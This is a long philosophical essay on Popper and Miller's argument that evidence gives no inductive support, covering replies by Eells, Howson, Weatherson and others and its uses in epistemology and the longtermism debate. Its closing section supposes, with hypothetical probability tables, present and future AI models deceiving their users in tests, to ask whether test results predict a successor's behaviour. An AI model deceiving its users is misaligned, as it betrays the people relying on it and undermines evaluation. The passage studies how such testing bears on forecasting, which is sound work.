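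Eells thinks Popper and Miller confused purely deductive support with support *for* a statement that the evidence happens to entail. Purely deductive support, he argues, is all or nothing, because either the evidence guarantees the truth of a statement or it doesn't. But the support for "h or e" comes in degrees, 0.3 for one forecaster and 0.1 for the other.

He doesn't deny that entailment matters. If e entails a statement, the statement's posterior probability is 1, and its support can't be negative. But the size of the support is 1 minus the prior, and no deductive relation between e and the statement fixes the prior. Someone who knows only that "a west wind" entails "rain or a west wind" can't tell whether the evidence raised the probability of "rain or a west wind" by 0.3 or by 0.1.

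Eells says this nondeductive aspect should count as inductive, because he takes induction to be the proper way of changing one's degrees of belief in response to evidence. On his reading, the theorem divides the support for h into inductive support for the entailed part and inductive countersupport for the conditional part. He thinks people overlook the inductive support for the entailed part because, once they can deduce that a statement is true, they rarely care how probable they thought it was beforehand.

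### What a defender can still say

A defender of premise 4 can accept all of Eells's numbers but deny that they show what he thinks. To do so, the defender must distinguish how someone comes to accept a statement from how much their belief in it changes. Suppose a clerk reads on a birth certificate that Anna is 34 and deduces that she is over 30. The probability of "Anna is over 30" rises a lot if the clerk had thought she was probably about 25, but hardly changes if the clerk had thought she was about 40. The size of the change depends on the clerk's earlier opinion, but the clerk needs no induction in either case to get from "34" to "over 30".

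This is a good reply to Eells's positive claim that the support for an entailed statement is inductive. His definition of induction is so broad that e gives inductive support even to itself. Seeing the coin land heads raises the probability of "the toss lands heads" from 1/2 to 1 with the original bag, and from 3/20 to 1 with a bag of one two-headed coin, one ordinary coin and eight two-tailed coins. The second change is larger because heads was less expected. But Hume wasn't asking how someone who has seen a coin land heads can know that it did, and it would be strange to call either change an inductive inference. In this sense the step from e to "h or e" is deductive, and premise 4 is true.

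But Gillies needs the whole increase in the probability of "h or e" to be free of induction, because he subtracts that increase from the support for h and says that any induction must be in what remains. Eells's tables do count against this stronger claim.

"h or e" is false only when e is false and h is false too. So the amount is the probability that e is false, multiplied by the probability that h is then also false:

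s(h ∨ e|e) = (1 − p(e))(1 − p(h|¬e))

The support for the conditional part has the same form, but with p(h|e) in place of p(h|¬e) and a minus sign:

s(h ∨ ¬e|e) = −(1 − p(e))(1 − p(h|e))

Adding them gives the support for h:

s(h|e) = (1 − p(e))(p(h|e) − p(h|¬e))

So e supports h exactly when h is more probable with e than without it. Most people have this comparison in mind when they ask whether one thing is evidence for another. The first forecaster thinks rain is more likely after a west wind than after other winds, and the second thinks it is less likely. They would have to look at weather records to find out who is right, because they can't work it out by logic.

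To tell whether e makes a difference to h, we have to compare the probability of h if e is true with its probability if e is false. Popper and Miller's division separates the two. The support for the entailed part depends on the probability of h if e is false, and the support for the conditional part depends on the probability of h if e is true, so neither alone shows whether e makes a difference. The conditional part can therefore lose probability whether or not e is relevant to h, and calling the support for the entailed part deductive doesn't show that nothing was learned.

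The two tosses show how this bears on Hume's problem. A head on the first toss raises the probability of "at least one of the tosses lands heads" by 1/4 for a coin known to be ordinary, but by 5/12 for an unknown coin from the original bag. The deductive relations are the same in both cases. The gain is larger for the unknown coin because its second toss tends to resemble its first, which makes two tails in a row more likely.

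So the size of the supposedly deductive gain depends on how far someone expects unobserved tosses to resemble observed ones. Hume questioned whether this assumption is justified. A defender can still say that deducing "at least one of the tosses lands heads" from a head on the first doesn't require the assumption, but the 5/12 depends on it.

*Weight of evidence*, on which Good wrote several papers, would fit premise 4 better as a measure of support. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if a hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the original bag, a head is certain if the coin is two-headed and has a probability of 1/4 if it isn't, so the ratio is 4. If e entails a statement, e has no chance of occurring when that statement is false, so the ratio is infinite (unless the statement was already certain). On this measure, support for an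 entailed statement is all or nothing, as Eells thought purely deductive support should be, and no longer depends on how surprising the evidence was.

But with weight of evidence, the support for the two parts no longer adds up to the support for the whole hypothesis. The ratio for the conditional part of the two-headed hypothesis is 2/5, because a head has a probability of 2/5 if the conditional is true and is certain if it is false. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, and multiplying the other part's infinite ratio by 2/5 doesn't give 4, the ratio for the whole hypothesis. A defender who adopts this measure gets a version of premise 4 that Eells's tables can't refute, but has to give up premise 3, and Gillies's argument needs both.

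In *Bayesianism II*, a survey of Bayesian philosophy, Easwaran (2011) accepts that the support for the first part is "clearly deductive" but still rejects the argument. One of his reasons involves a mistake for which Popper criticized the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1954: using "confirmation" both for how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and for how much the evidence raises its probability. Easwaran thinks Popper made the same mistake in 1983, by explaining the posterior probability of h without showing whether it had gone up or down.

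This can't be right as a description of the theorem, because every term in Popper and Miller's sum is a change in probability, but it does fit premise 4. Entailment explains why "h or e" ends up with a probability of 1, but not how far the probability had to rise. Anyone who calls the rise purely deductive because the end point follows deductively confuses the rise with the end point.

Easwaran does agree with the argument that deductive and inductive support are hard to tell apart. Someone who sees a black raven learns by deduction that this bird is not a counterexample to "all ravens are black", which gives the law some minor deductive support. He thinks the more interesting question is how much the sighting supports the claim that *other* ravens are black. By the formula above, the answer depends on whether the others are more likely to be black if this one is than if it isn't. A person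 can believe that they are without disputing anything Popper and Miller proved.

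## Why "if the evidence, then the hypothesis" loses probability

Seeing heads lowers the probability of "if the toss lands heads, the coin is two-headed" because this material conditional is true whenever the coin lands tails, and seeing heads rules those cases out. This fall is the part of the theorem that sounds worst for induction, since it seems to make heads a poorer sign of a two-headed coin than people thought, but it has nothing to do with how good a sign heads is.

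### Two tickets on one toss

Before the toss, the conditional about the two-headed coin can come out true in two ways. Half the time the coin lands tails and the conditional is automatically true, because its "if" clause is false. The other half of the time it lands heads, and then the conditional is true with probability 2/3. Its prior probability is the average of the two:

p(h ∨ ¬e) = p(¬e) × 1 + p(e) × p(h|e) = 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6

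A toss of heads eliminates the automatic cases and leaves a probability of 2/3. This is the conditional probability p(h|e), which was 2/3 before the toss and still is.

Betting prices illustrate the difference between the probability of a material conditional and a conditional probability. Bayes treated a conditional probability as the fair price of a contract that takes effect only if the condition is met, as Howson (2000) explains in *Hume's Problem*. Suppose a bookmaker sells two tickets. The first pays £6 if the material conditional is true, so it pays whenever the toss lands tails. It is worth £5 before the toss and £4 after a head. The second pays £6 if the coin is two-headed, but the bookmaker refunds the price if the toss lands tails. It is worth £4 both before the toss and after a head. The first ticket loses £1 only because the toss can no longer land tails.

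The conditional can lose almost all of its probability when the evidence is unlikely. Read as a material conditional, "if this ticket wins the lottery, lightning will strike its owner today" is almost certainly true, because the ticket will almost certainly lose. If the ticket wins, the conditional becomes almost certainly false. This drop in probability is no reason to think that winning protects people from lightning.

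Philosophers disagree about what "if" means in ordinary speech. McGee (1985) says they settled on the material conditional to give "if" sentences truth conditions, sometimes as a proposal for reforming scientific language. Someone asked how likely the coin is to be two-headed if the toss lands heads will normally ignore tails and answer 2/3. Learning that the toss landed heads can't lower this figure, because *conditionalisation*, the Bayesian rule of moving from p(h) to p(h|e) on learning e, leaves every probability conditional on e unchanged. But someone told that evidence always lowers the probability of "if e then h" will naturally think the figure falls.

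Confusing the material conditional with the conditional probability may make premise 5 look better than it is, although the proof doesn't depend on this confusion. In the ordinary sense of "if", "if e then h" describes fairly well what a hypothesis adds to the evidence, namely the connection between them. But only the material conditional loses probability, and most of its initial probability may come from cases in which e is false.

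### What the toss can't teach

A less comfortable consequence for Bayesians is that if learning e never changes p(h|e), then learning e can't justify p(h|e) either. Anyone could have worked out before the toss how much a head would support each hypothesis.

Suppose three people are about to watch two tosses. The first is sure that the coin is ordinary. The second thinks that it came from the original bag of three, so that tosses tend to repeat. The third thinks that the tossing machine tends to alternate. They give these probabilities to the possible results:

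| | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no pattern | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Expects repetition | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Expects alternation | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

The first toss then lands heads:

| | "The second toss lands heads" | "If the first toss lands heads, so does the second" |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no pattern | 1/2 to 1/2 | 3/4 to 1/2 |
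| Expects repetition | 1/2 to 5/6 | 11/12 to 5/6 |
| Expects alternation | 1/2 to 1/6 | 7/12 to 1/6 |

All three obey the laws of probability, see the same toss and update by the same rule. They also agreed beforehand that each toss had an even chance of landing heads. Yet one ends up nearly sure of a second head and another nearly sure of a tail. They differ only because they gave different values to p(second head|first head) before the toss.

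The first head can't show who was right, since all three gave it a probability of 1/2. A longer run could help someone undecided among the three views, but only because that person had already decided how probable each view made such a run and how much credence to give each view at the start.

So Popper and Miller were right that updating doesn't justify induction. Whatever is inductive about expecting a second head is already in the prior, which I take to include both the starting probability of each hypothesis and how the hypotheses and the evidence depend on each other. We don't need the theorem to see this, and others saw it much earlier. Norton quotes Bertrand Russell's conclusion that scientific inference requires "principles which experience cannot render even probable".

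### A table that looks red

Epistemologists have also used the inequality in an argument about perception. In 2000 the philosopher James Pryor defended a view called *dogmatism*. He held that when a table looks red to someone, the experience can by itself justify believing that it is red, even if the person has no prior reason to think that their eyesight is reliable or that the lighting is normal. Evidence of odd lighting would still undermine the justification.

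White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an experience justifies such a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would produce the same experience. One of his three objections is probabilistic and uses the example in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, where the alternative is a white table under red lights.

A warehouse holds 100 tables. Twenty are red and look red, five are white but stand under red lamps, and the other 75 don't look red. Someone picks a table at random, and it looks red. The probability that it is red rises from 0.2 to 20/25, or 0.8. The probability that it is *not* a white table under a red lamp falls from 0.95 to 0.8.

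The second statement is false only if the table looks red and isn't, so in this warehouse it is equivalent to "if the table looks red, it is red", the conditional part of the hypothesis. According to the dogmatist, someone can come to believe that the table is red just by looking, and can then infer that no lamp is fooling them. But the table's looking red makes it more likely that a lamp is fooling them. It would be odd if an experience that counts against a statement could give someone their first reason to believe it.

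In *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, Jehle and Weatherson (2012) attribute arguments of this kind to Stewart Cohen as well as White. They also credit Popper and Miller (1987) with a stronger result than the inequality Jehle and Weatherson need, and with noticing its importance for probabilistic models of learning.

The argument also limits how probable the experience can make "the table is red". Brian Miller sets out the reasoning in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* (2016), though he rejects it. After the experience, "the table is red" can't be more probable than "no lamp is fooling me", because the first entails the second, and "no lamp is fooling me" can't be more probable than it was before the experience. So someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a white table under a red lamp can't end up more than 50% confident that the table is red, however red it looks.

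### Replies for the dogmatist

One reply accepts the ceiling but denies that it is a problem. A person might need to be confident beforehand that no lamp would fool them, but that confidence need not be what justifies their belief about the table. Brian Miller traces this idea to Nico Silins but thinks it concedes too much.

His own reply is that the person learns more than White's argument assumes. White has the person update only on "the table looks red to me". A dogmatist thinks that the experience also directly justifies "the table is red", so the person should update on that too. If the experience raises the probability that the table is red to 0.97, then the probability that a lamp isn't making a table of another colour look red must be at least 0.97, up from 0.95. The inequality is still true, but it no longer describes this case. Brian Miller points to a comparable discussion in a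 paper Pryor published in 2013. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* also defends Pryor against White's charge that dogmatism is inconsistent with Bayesianism.

This seems a good reply about tables, but it doesn't help with induction, because nobody thinks that seeing one toss land heads lets you see how the next one will land. Someone predicting the second toss has only the first to update on.

Jehle and Weatherson attack the proof instead. It divides the possibilities into those in which e is true and those in which e is false, so it relies on the classical principle that every statement is either true or not. *Intuitionistic logic* doesn't include that principle. Jehle and Weatherson construct an intuitionistic model in which learning e raises the probability of "if e then h" from an arbitrarily low value to 1. They also show that someone who is confident in classical logic, but not quite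 certain of it, can consistently assign the conditional a higher probability after learning e.

This reply would also apply to Popper and Miller, who assume classical logic. But it would be strange if whether people can learn from a coin toss depended on whether they doubt "e or not e". Weatherson himself later wrote that most philosophers would probably find the reply's drawbacks too great.

### Knowing the conditional in advance

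Weatherson (2014) uses the inequality in *Probability and Scepticism* to raise a problem about everything people believe beyond their evidence. Let e be all of someone's evidence and h something they infer from it. If they know h, they should be able to know "if e then h", which follows from h. The problem is to say whether they know this conditional because of their evidence or knew it without any.

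It is hard to see how anyone could learn "if the evidence, then the hypothesis" from the evidence, since no part of the evidence makes it more probable. For example, with a coin from the original bag, "if both tosses land heads, the coin is two-headed" starts with a probability of 11/12, then falls to 5/6 after the first head and 4/5 after the second.

Weatherson describes a lottery in which someone seems to learn a statement from evidence that, taken together, makes it less probable. A ticket lists 20 results of a coin toss and wins only if all 20 match, so its owner is almost certain to lose. A completely reliable friend says that the first 19 match, and the probability of losing drops to 0.5. Another friend, whom the owner trusts at 99%, then says that the last one doesn't match, and the probability rises to 0.995. That is lower than it was at the start, yet the owner seems to have learned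 that the ticket lost. But the second friend's report, which seems to provide the knowledge, did raise the probability of losing, whereas nothing in e ever raises the probability of "if e then h".

The other option is that people can know the conditional without evidence. John Hawthorne made a case for this in his 2002 paper "Deeply Contingent A Priori Knowledge". A *deeply contingent* claim is one whose truth isn't guaranteed by what its words mean. Gareth Evans, who introduced the notion, thought it intolerable that anyone should know such a claim without evidence. Roughly, Hawthorne argues that if a scientist can reasonably infer a theory from some data, then a sufficiently clever thinker could have gone through the possible data beforehand and worked out the conditional that if those data came in, the theory would be true. The scientist would still need the data to accept the theory itself.

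The theorem fits Hawthorne's view fairly well, since the conditional is most probable before the evidence arrives. An empiricist will still ask how anyone could know, without evidence, that it isn't the case that e is true and h is false. People can easily answer this for the coin because they know what was in the bag, but they learned that from earlier experience. Hume's bread example has nothing comparable to the bag that they could use to answer the question.

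Weatherson thinks that both this option and giving up conditionalisation are defensible, but he suspects that giving up conditionalisation is better. Always conditionalising, he argues, is like accepting only those conclusions that follow from conditionals one already believed. A rational person would have to settle every "if" before inquiry starts and then just collect evidence. In his view, people sometimes can't see what a piece of evidence supports until they have it. That is realistic, but it only moves the problem of induction, because we can still ask what justifies someone in revising p(h|e) on seeing e.

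### Does this concede Popper's point?

Howson's account centres on the view that induction needs assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply. He thinks Hume's argument is correct, and that Hume made a great logical discovery in finding that a sound inductive inference needs an assumption that weights some possibilities more than others. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, Howson treats probability theory as a logic of consistency. People can use it to work out what their starting assumptions and evidence commit them to, but not to justify those assumptions. In a later article, *Hume's theorem*, Howson (2013) argues that the probability calculus itself supports Hume.

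A follower of Popper can fairly say that this concedes the point. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, points out that Howson calls inductive inference "non-ampliative", meaning that its conclusions contain no more than its premises. If so, the person who expected repetition guessed in advance that tosses repeat, saw a head and drew the consequences, without using induction to get from one head to the next. Popper described science similarly, as guesses followed by deduction, although he wouldn't have called the result a probability that anyone has reason to trust.

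Howson answers that deduction doesn't justify its premises either, and nobody concludes from this that deductive reasoning is impossible. A Bayesian can admit that the prior is an assumption and still say that, given the prior, one head makes another more probable. In 1983 Popper and Miller claimed to show that this increase isn't inductive even if one grants the prior. The need for a prior doesn't support that stronger claim. So I think Howson concedes the important point that Popper shared with Hume, but not the new claim that Popper and Miller made in *Nature*.

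Howson suggests that Bayesians can be relaxed about the prior, but his account needs the rule of conditionalisation to be justified even when the prior isn't. De Canson argues that the two can't be separated in this way. She distinguishes two versions of the rule. On the weaker version, someone who expected alternation must not combine that prior with a posterior of 5/6 for a second head, but the rule leaves open which of the two is wrong. On the stronger version, anyone who has that prior *ought* to adopt a posterior of 1/6. Howson needs the stronger version, because only that version determines what people should infer. But if it was unreasonable to expect alternation, it is hard to see why anyone ought to believe what follows from that expectation.

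## Why evidence cannot rank hypotheses that all entail it

If the prior already settles what each observation would support, it also settles how some rival laws compare after that observation. Popper based a second argument against probabilistic induction on this. People often confuse it with the 1983 theorem, partly because he published both in the same year and drew much the same conclusion from both. He set out the second argument in an addendum, dated January 1981, to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper 1983). In 1985 he restated his case, with further proofs, in *The Non-existence of Probabilistic Inductive Support*.

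### The ratio result

Suppose that two hypotheses, g and b, both entail the evidence e. Then p(e|g) and p(e|b) are both 1, and Bayes's theorem gives

p(g|e) = p(g)/p(e) and p(b|e) = p(b)/p(e)

Dividing the first by the second cancels p(e):

p(g|e)/p(b|e) = p(g)/p(b)

So the ratio of their probabilities is the same before and after the evidence.

Masrani (2019) gives a simplified version of the proof in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, posted in 2021. He takes e to be a series of reports that all the swans observed in Austria were white, g to be "all swans are white", and b to be "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Someone who thought g ten times as probable as b before seeing any swans will still think so after seeing a million white ones in Austria, and someone who favoured b will still favour it.

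Popper called the result "shattering", because favourable evidence "leaves everything precisely as it was". He exaggerated, since the evidence raises the probability of both laws. If e had a prior probability of 1/2, g might go from 0.2 to 0.4 and b from 0.02 to 0.04. If we measure support by the difference between posterior and prior, g gets ten times as much support as b. Popper's claim that the evidence supports neither law better than the other is true only if we measure support by the ratio of posterior to prior, which is 2 for both.

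The 1983 theorem concerns a single hypothesis, which Popper and Miller split to argue that the evidence does not support the part that goes beyond it. The ratio result compares whole hypotheses. According to this result, the evidence supports each of them, but that support cannot discriminate between them.

### Rivals made to fit

In Popper's example, people have seen a million white swans in Greece, Italy and France and no swans anywhere else. The rival to the law that all swans are white is that they are white in those countries, red in England and Scandinavia, green in Central Asia, blue in Africa and black in Australia. He argued that anyone can construct such a rival for any theory. Evidence always covers a limited range of places, velocities or energies, so the rival only has to agree with the theory inside that range and differ from it outside.

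He thought that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation stood in this relation in 1917. He even included the slow shift in Mercury's orbit in the shared evidence, because he believed nobody then saw it as a serious problem for Newton's theory. A Bayesian can dispute this, because the two theories arguably did not give the evidence the same probability. Einstein's theory predicted the shift without extra assumptions, while Newtonians had to suppose something like an unseen planet.

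Popper claimed that no hypothesis can rationally reach a probability of even 1/2, however good the evidence, because one can always add more rivals. If n incompatible hypotheses all entail the evidence and start out equally probable, none can end up above 1/n. But this depends on his condition that the priors are "not too different to start with". If there are infinitely many rivals, equal priors would all have to be zero, as he pointed out himself. So anyone who gives any of these hypotheses a positive probability has to favour some over others.

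### Can priors favour simpler laws?

Most Bayesians would answer Popper by giving the violet law a very low prior. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that "Popper was wrong" and argues that an arbitrary, overcomplicated construction designed to fit existing observations shouldn't get the same prior as a specific, independently motivated theory.

Popper anticipated this answer. He admitted that the rival may not be simple or beautiful, "but this is a different question". He was right that the preference for the white-swan law doesn't come from the Austrian evidence. That preference is also hard to derive from logic, since both laws give every swan exactly one colour and neither entails the other. People distrust the violet law because they have learned from experience that birds of one species tend to look alike and that national borders don't affect plumage. The reply therefore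 explains how a Bayesian can reach the sensible ranking, but it doesn't answer Hume's question.

### Evidence that a hypothesis makes only probable

Many scientific hypotheses don't entail the evidence for them. In general,

p(g|e)/p(b|e) = p(g)/p(b) × p(e|g)/p(e|b)

The last factor, the *Bayes factor*, compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted the evidence. Popper's result is the case where it equals 1.

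Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and another is that 50% are, and someone initially thinks the second is ten times as probable. In a random sample of ten swans, nine are white. This result has a probability of 0.387 under the first hypothesis and 0.0098 under the second, so the Bayes factor is about 40. The evidence therefore reverses the ranking, moving the odds from 10 to 1 against the first hypothesis to about 4 to 1 in its favour.

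Even an exact law may not make an observation certain, because instruments fail and people make errors in processing data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses this point against Popper's account of refutation, since an apparent conflict between a theory and an observation may come from a faulty instrument. For the same reason, Bayes factors between independently developed theories are rarely exactly 1.

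But the reply doesn't deal with rivals made to fit the evidence. If the ten swans all came from Austria, "90% of swans are white in Austria and 10% are white elsewhere" gives the sample the same probability as "90% of swans are white everywhere". The Bayes factor is again 1, although neither hypothesis entails the evidence. Martin and colleagues also point out that Popper's argument needs only that the evidence fit both hypotheses equally well.

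### Looking outside Austria

Further evidence can decide between the original rivals, since a single white swan in Sweden refutes the violet law. Popper accepted that evidence can "knock out" a hypothesis it contradicts. His difficulty is that "white in Austria and Sweden, violet elsewhere" survives, and another such rival will survive the next trip.

The surviving rivals don't always keep the probability of "All swans are white" down. Suppose that ornithologists survey an endless list of countries in a fixed order, and that this law starts with a probability of 1%. The other 99% goes to laws on which swans are white up to some country on the list and violet in every later one. Half of that 99% goes to the law on which the colour changes after the first country, a quarter to the one on which it changes after the second, an eighth to the next, and so on.

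The first of these rivals starts out almost 50 times as probable as the white law. Surveys that find only white swans in eleven countries refute the first ten rivals. The surviving rivals had a combined initial probability of less than 0.1%, so the probability of the white law rises from 1% to 91%. The ratio between its probability and that of each surviving rival doesn't change. For example, the white law is about 21 times as probable as the next rival both before and after the surveys.

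*Applying Popper's Probability* (2014) discusses a related objection that Popper made to the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys (not the Richard Jeffrey of the 1984 letter). Jeffreys had a formula by which a law's repeated success makes its next prediction almost certain. Popper took two hypotheses that agree on every result so far but disagree on the next, and argued that the formula would make both the next result and its opposite almost certain. The paper calls this situation "the classical decisive experiment" and adds that such experiments are rarer than some people would like. The swan survey produces no contradiction, because after eleven countries with white swans, the twelfth has a 96% chance of white swans and a 4% chance of violet ones. Repeated success makes a law's predictions almost certain in the long run, but doesn't guarantee that they will be almost certain by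 any particular observation.

How long that takes depends on the prior. If someone gave all 99% to the law under which the colour changes after the thousandth country, eleven surveys would leave the white law at 1%.

### Does this make induction impossible?

Masrani concludes that "probabilistic induction is impossible" from the result that evidence can't favour "all swans are white" over the violet law. He allows critics only two replies, that the hypothesis isn't a general law or that it is one but doesn't make the evidence certain, and he considers the second a contradiction. Statistical laws show that it isn't. "Every radium-226 atom has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years" applies everywhere and always, but it makes very few observations certain.

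A critic can also accept the ratio result and reject the inference. To keep the numbers small, suppose that swans within each region are all the same colour:

| In Austria | Elsewhere | Before | After seeing white swans in Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| White | Violet | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Violet | White | 0.1 | 0 |
| Violet | Violet | 0.4 | 0 |

"White everywhere" is four times as probable as Masrani's violet law both before and after the evidence. Yet the probability that swans *elsewhere* are white rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which most people would call induction. It rises because the Austrian swans refute "violet everywhere", which had accounted for most of the chance that swans elsewhere were violet.

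Popper also inferred from the ratio result that the evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that covers "precisely e and no more". The table counts against this too, because a claim about swans outside Austria gained 0.3 even though it isn't part of a report about Austria. Popper could split that claim in turn and call the gain deductive, but then he would be relying on the 1983 argument.

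Masrani is right that the laws of probability don't by themselves favour what he calls good generalisations over bad ones. With a different prior, the same swans could count against white swans elsewhere, as with the three people watching the coin tosses. This claim is weaker than his conclusion, and many people who reject the conclusion could accept it. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, doubts that anyone can solve the problem by assuming only that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. *Why Not Bayes* holds that every inductive logic has to limit how the world can be, beyond ruling out contradictions. Gemes (1997), in *Inductive Skepticism and the Probability Calculus I*, argues that belief in induction and scepticism about it are both logically consistent, so no purely formal proof can settle the matter. He finds flaws in another of Popper's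 sceptical proofs, and in a proof for the other side by Harold Jeffreys that John Earman later defended.

Popper's own method has the same limitation. The Austrian swans refute neither law, so someone who only discards refuted theories has no more reason than a Bayesian to prefer the white law to the violet one. Popper thought that a well-tested theory is very probably close to the truth, in the sense of agreeing well with some of the facts, because its success would otherwise be an improbable accident. This reasoning applies equally to the violet law, which has had the same success in Austria. To prefer the white law, a follower of Popper needs a reason other than the test results, such as its simplicity or the quality of its explanation.

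In a later blog post, *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani reads the problem of induction more narrowly, as a limit on what evidence logically entails. He now calls it perfectly reasonable to argue that Susan will be late for work because she has been late before. He also quotes a passage in which Popper describes a machine that observes coloured balls rolling past, counts them and learns simple regularities. Popper agreed that the machine learns from experience, but denied that it could find out by induction whether its method suited its world. Its builders had to adjust it beforehand to the kind of law it would meet, and a Bayesian could say much the same about a prior.

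### Possibility in place of probability

Martin and colleagues take Popper's two arguments as good reason to doubt that probability solves the problem of induction. They propose measuring how *possible* a hypothesis is given the evidence, without a prior.

Their method needs a list of specific hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible result. Suppose that the sun has risen on each of ten days. The specific hypotheses are the values from 0 to 1 for the daily chance of a sunrise. They measure how well a value fits a result by dividing the probability that value gives the result by the highest probability any value gives it. The possibility of a value is the probability, if that value is correct, of a result that fits it no better than the actual result does.

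For example, if the chance of a sunrise each day is 0.9, only nine sunrises in ten days (probability 0.39) or eight (0.19) would fit that chance better than ten do. The possibility of 0.9 is therefore 1 − 0.39 − 0.19 = 0.42, which is a p-value.

A broader hypothesis gets the highest possibility of any value it includes, so "the chance is between 0.7 and 0.9" also gets 0.42. Probabilities add up instead, so someone can make a claim probable by joining enough explanations with "or", even if none of them fits the evidence well.

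Martin and colleagues say that a hypothesis has *genuine support* only if no conflicting explanation is as good or better. In their terms, every specific hypothesis that conflicts with it must have a possibility below 1. They measure the support by subtracting the possibility of the hypothesis's denial from 1. After ten sunrises, "the chance is above 0.9" has genuine support of 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. "The chance is exactly 1" has none, because 0.98 also has a possibility of 1. (By their formula, so does every value from about 0.963 upwards. They put the start of that range at 0.9, but this conflicts with the 0.42.)

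They also derive a single estimate of the probability of the next sunrise by minimising the worst expected loss. It generally lies between Laplace's answer and the one that follows from a prior Harold Jeffreys recommended. After ten days, those two answers are 0.917 and 0.955.

For Masrani's swans, the method produces a tie. A specific hypothesis that entails the evidence always has a possibility of 1, so both laws are fully possible and neither has genuine support against the other. Reporting a tie is more honest about what the evidence shows than giving a ranking that comes entirely from the prior, but it gives no reason to expect white swans in Sweden. The tie also appears only if the violet law is on the list of hypotheses. In the sunrise problem, the model assumes that the chance of a sunrise stays the same from day to day, and Martin and colleagues say openly that they take the model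 as given. This excludes "the sun rises for ten days and never again" from the list, so the assumption that Hume questioned is now built into the list instead of the prior.

They also argue that their method escapes the 1983 theorem because the conditional part of a hypothesis can end up with positive support. But a positive final value doesn't show that the value rose. Take the conditional "if the sun rises on all ten days, the chance is above 0.9". It is false only if the sun rises on all ten days and the chance is 0.9 or less. On any prior, the probability of that combination is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The conditional was therefore at least 65% probable before the first sunrise, and its support afterwards is 0.58.

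Martin and colleagues don't calculate a starting value for the conditional. If we use this lower limit, the conditional part can't gain under their method either, because a specific hypothesis's possibility is never less than the probability it gave to the actual result.

### The dispute over longtermism

The ratio result also came up in a debate about *strong longtermism*. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend this view, argue that people evaluating an action can often ignore, at least at first, its effects over the next hundred or even thousand years and concentrate on the further future. Masrani criticised the view in *A case against strong longtermism*, and Chugg (2020) followed on 26 December with *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*.

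Chugg objected to estimates such as Greaves and MacAskill's supposition that $1 billion in grants could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. He wrote that one person could say 5% and another 10⁻¹⁹%, and that no data would decide between them. He added that the Bayesian approach behind such numbers "relies on the provably false probabilistic induction".

A commenter replied that scepticism about induction applies to all forecasts, not just long-range ones. The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose estimates Chugg preferred, uses past studies of bednets to predict that they will keep preventing malaria. Someone who rejects induction should also reject that prediction, and should think a person who jumps from a tenth-floor balcony is as likely to float upwards as to fall. Another commenter pointed out that the proof shows only that a ratio stays the same, and that people use later evidence,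 priors or a preference for simplicity to reject contrived theories.

Chugg answered that we expect to fall because general relativity explains why we would, and because it has survived scrutiny. But a theory in which general relativity holds until midnight and people float afterwards has passed all the same tests. Chugg could fairly call it a bad explanation, but he would then be choosing between the theories on grounds other than the evidence, as a Bayesian does with a prior.

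The objection seems right, and Chugg's case is stronger without the proof. New studies can correct GiveWell's figures, but nobody can yet check a guess about the next thousand years. Chugg conceded that this is a difference of degree, and argued that people should be more sceptical of an estimate the more guesses it depends on. That is sensible, but presumably we trust one kind of estimate more than another because it has been right more often.

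## Can observations of present AI models support claims about future ones?

The grants that Greaves and MacAskill imagined were meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI systems that nobody has built yet. Developers can only test the models they have and use the results to draw conclusions about later ones. If Popper and Miller are right, no test of a present model gives an inductive reason to expect anything of its successor.

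### One model and its successor

Let e be "the present model deceives its users in a given test" and h be "its successor will deceive its users in that test". Suppose someone thinks the tendency is likely to carry over, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to both models deceiving, 0.1 to only the present one, 0.2 to only the successor and 0.4 to neither. Before the test, p(e) is 0.4 and p(h) is 0.5. If the present model deceives its users, the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

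The entailed part of h, "at least one of the two models deceives its users", rises in probability by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. The conditional part, "if the present model deceives its users, so will its successor", falls by 0.15, from 0.9 to 0.75. A follower of Popper and Miller would say that the test result supports only the part of h that it entails, and counts against everything in h that goes beyond it.

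Two other people also start with p(e) = 0.4 and p(h) = 0.5. One thinks the developer will train the successor so differently that the present model provides no evidence about it. The other expects the developer to fix the problems its tests expose and miss the rest, so that a failure in the present model makes one in the successor less likely.

| What the person expects | Both deceive | Only the present model | Only the successor | Neither |
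|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tendency carries over | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The two models are unrelated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The developer fixes exposed faults | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The present model then deceives its users:

| What the person expects | h | Entailed part | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tendency carries over | 0.5 to 0.75 (+0.25) | 0.6 to 1 (+0.4) | 0.9 to 0.75 (−0.15) |
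| The two models are unrelated | 0.5 to 0.5 (0) | 0.7 to 1 (+0.3) | 0.8 to 0.5 (−0.3) |
| The developer fixes exposed faults | 0.5 to 0.25 (−0.25) | 0.8 to 1 (+0.2) | 0.7 to 0.25 (−0.45) |

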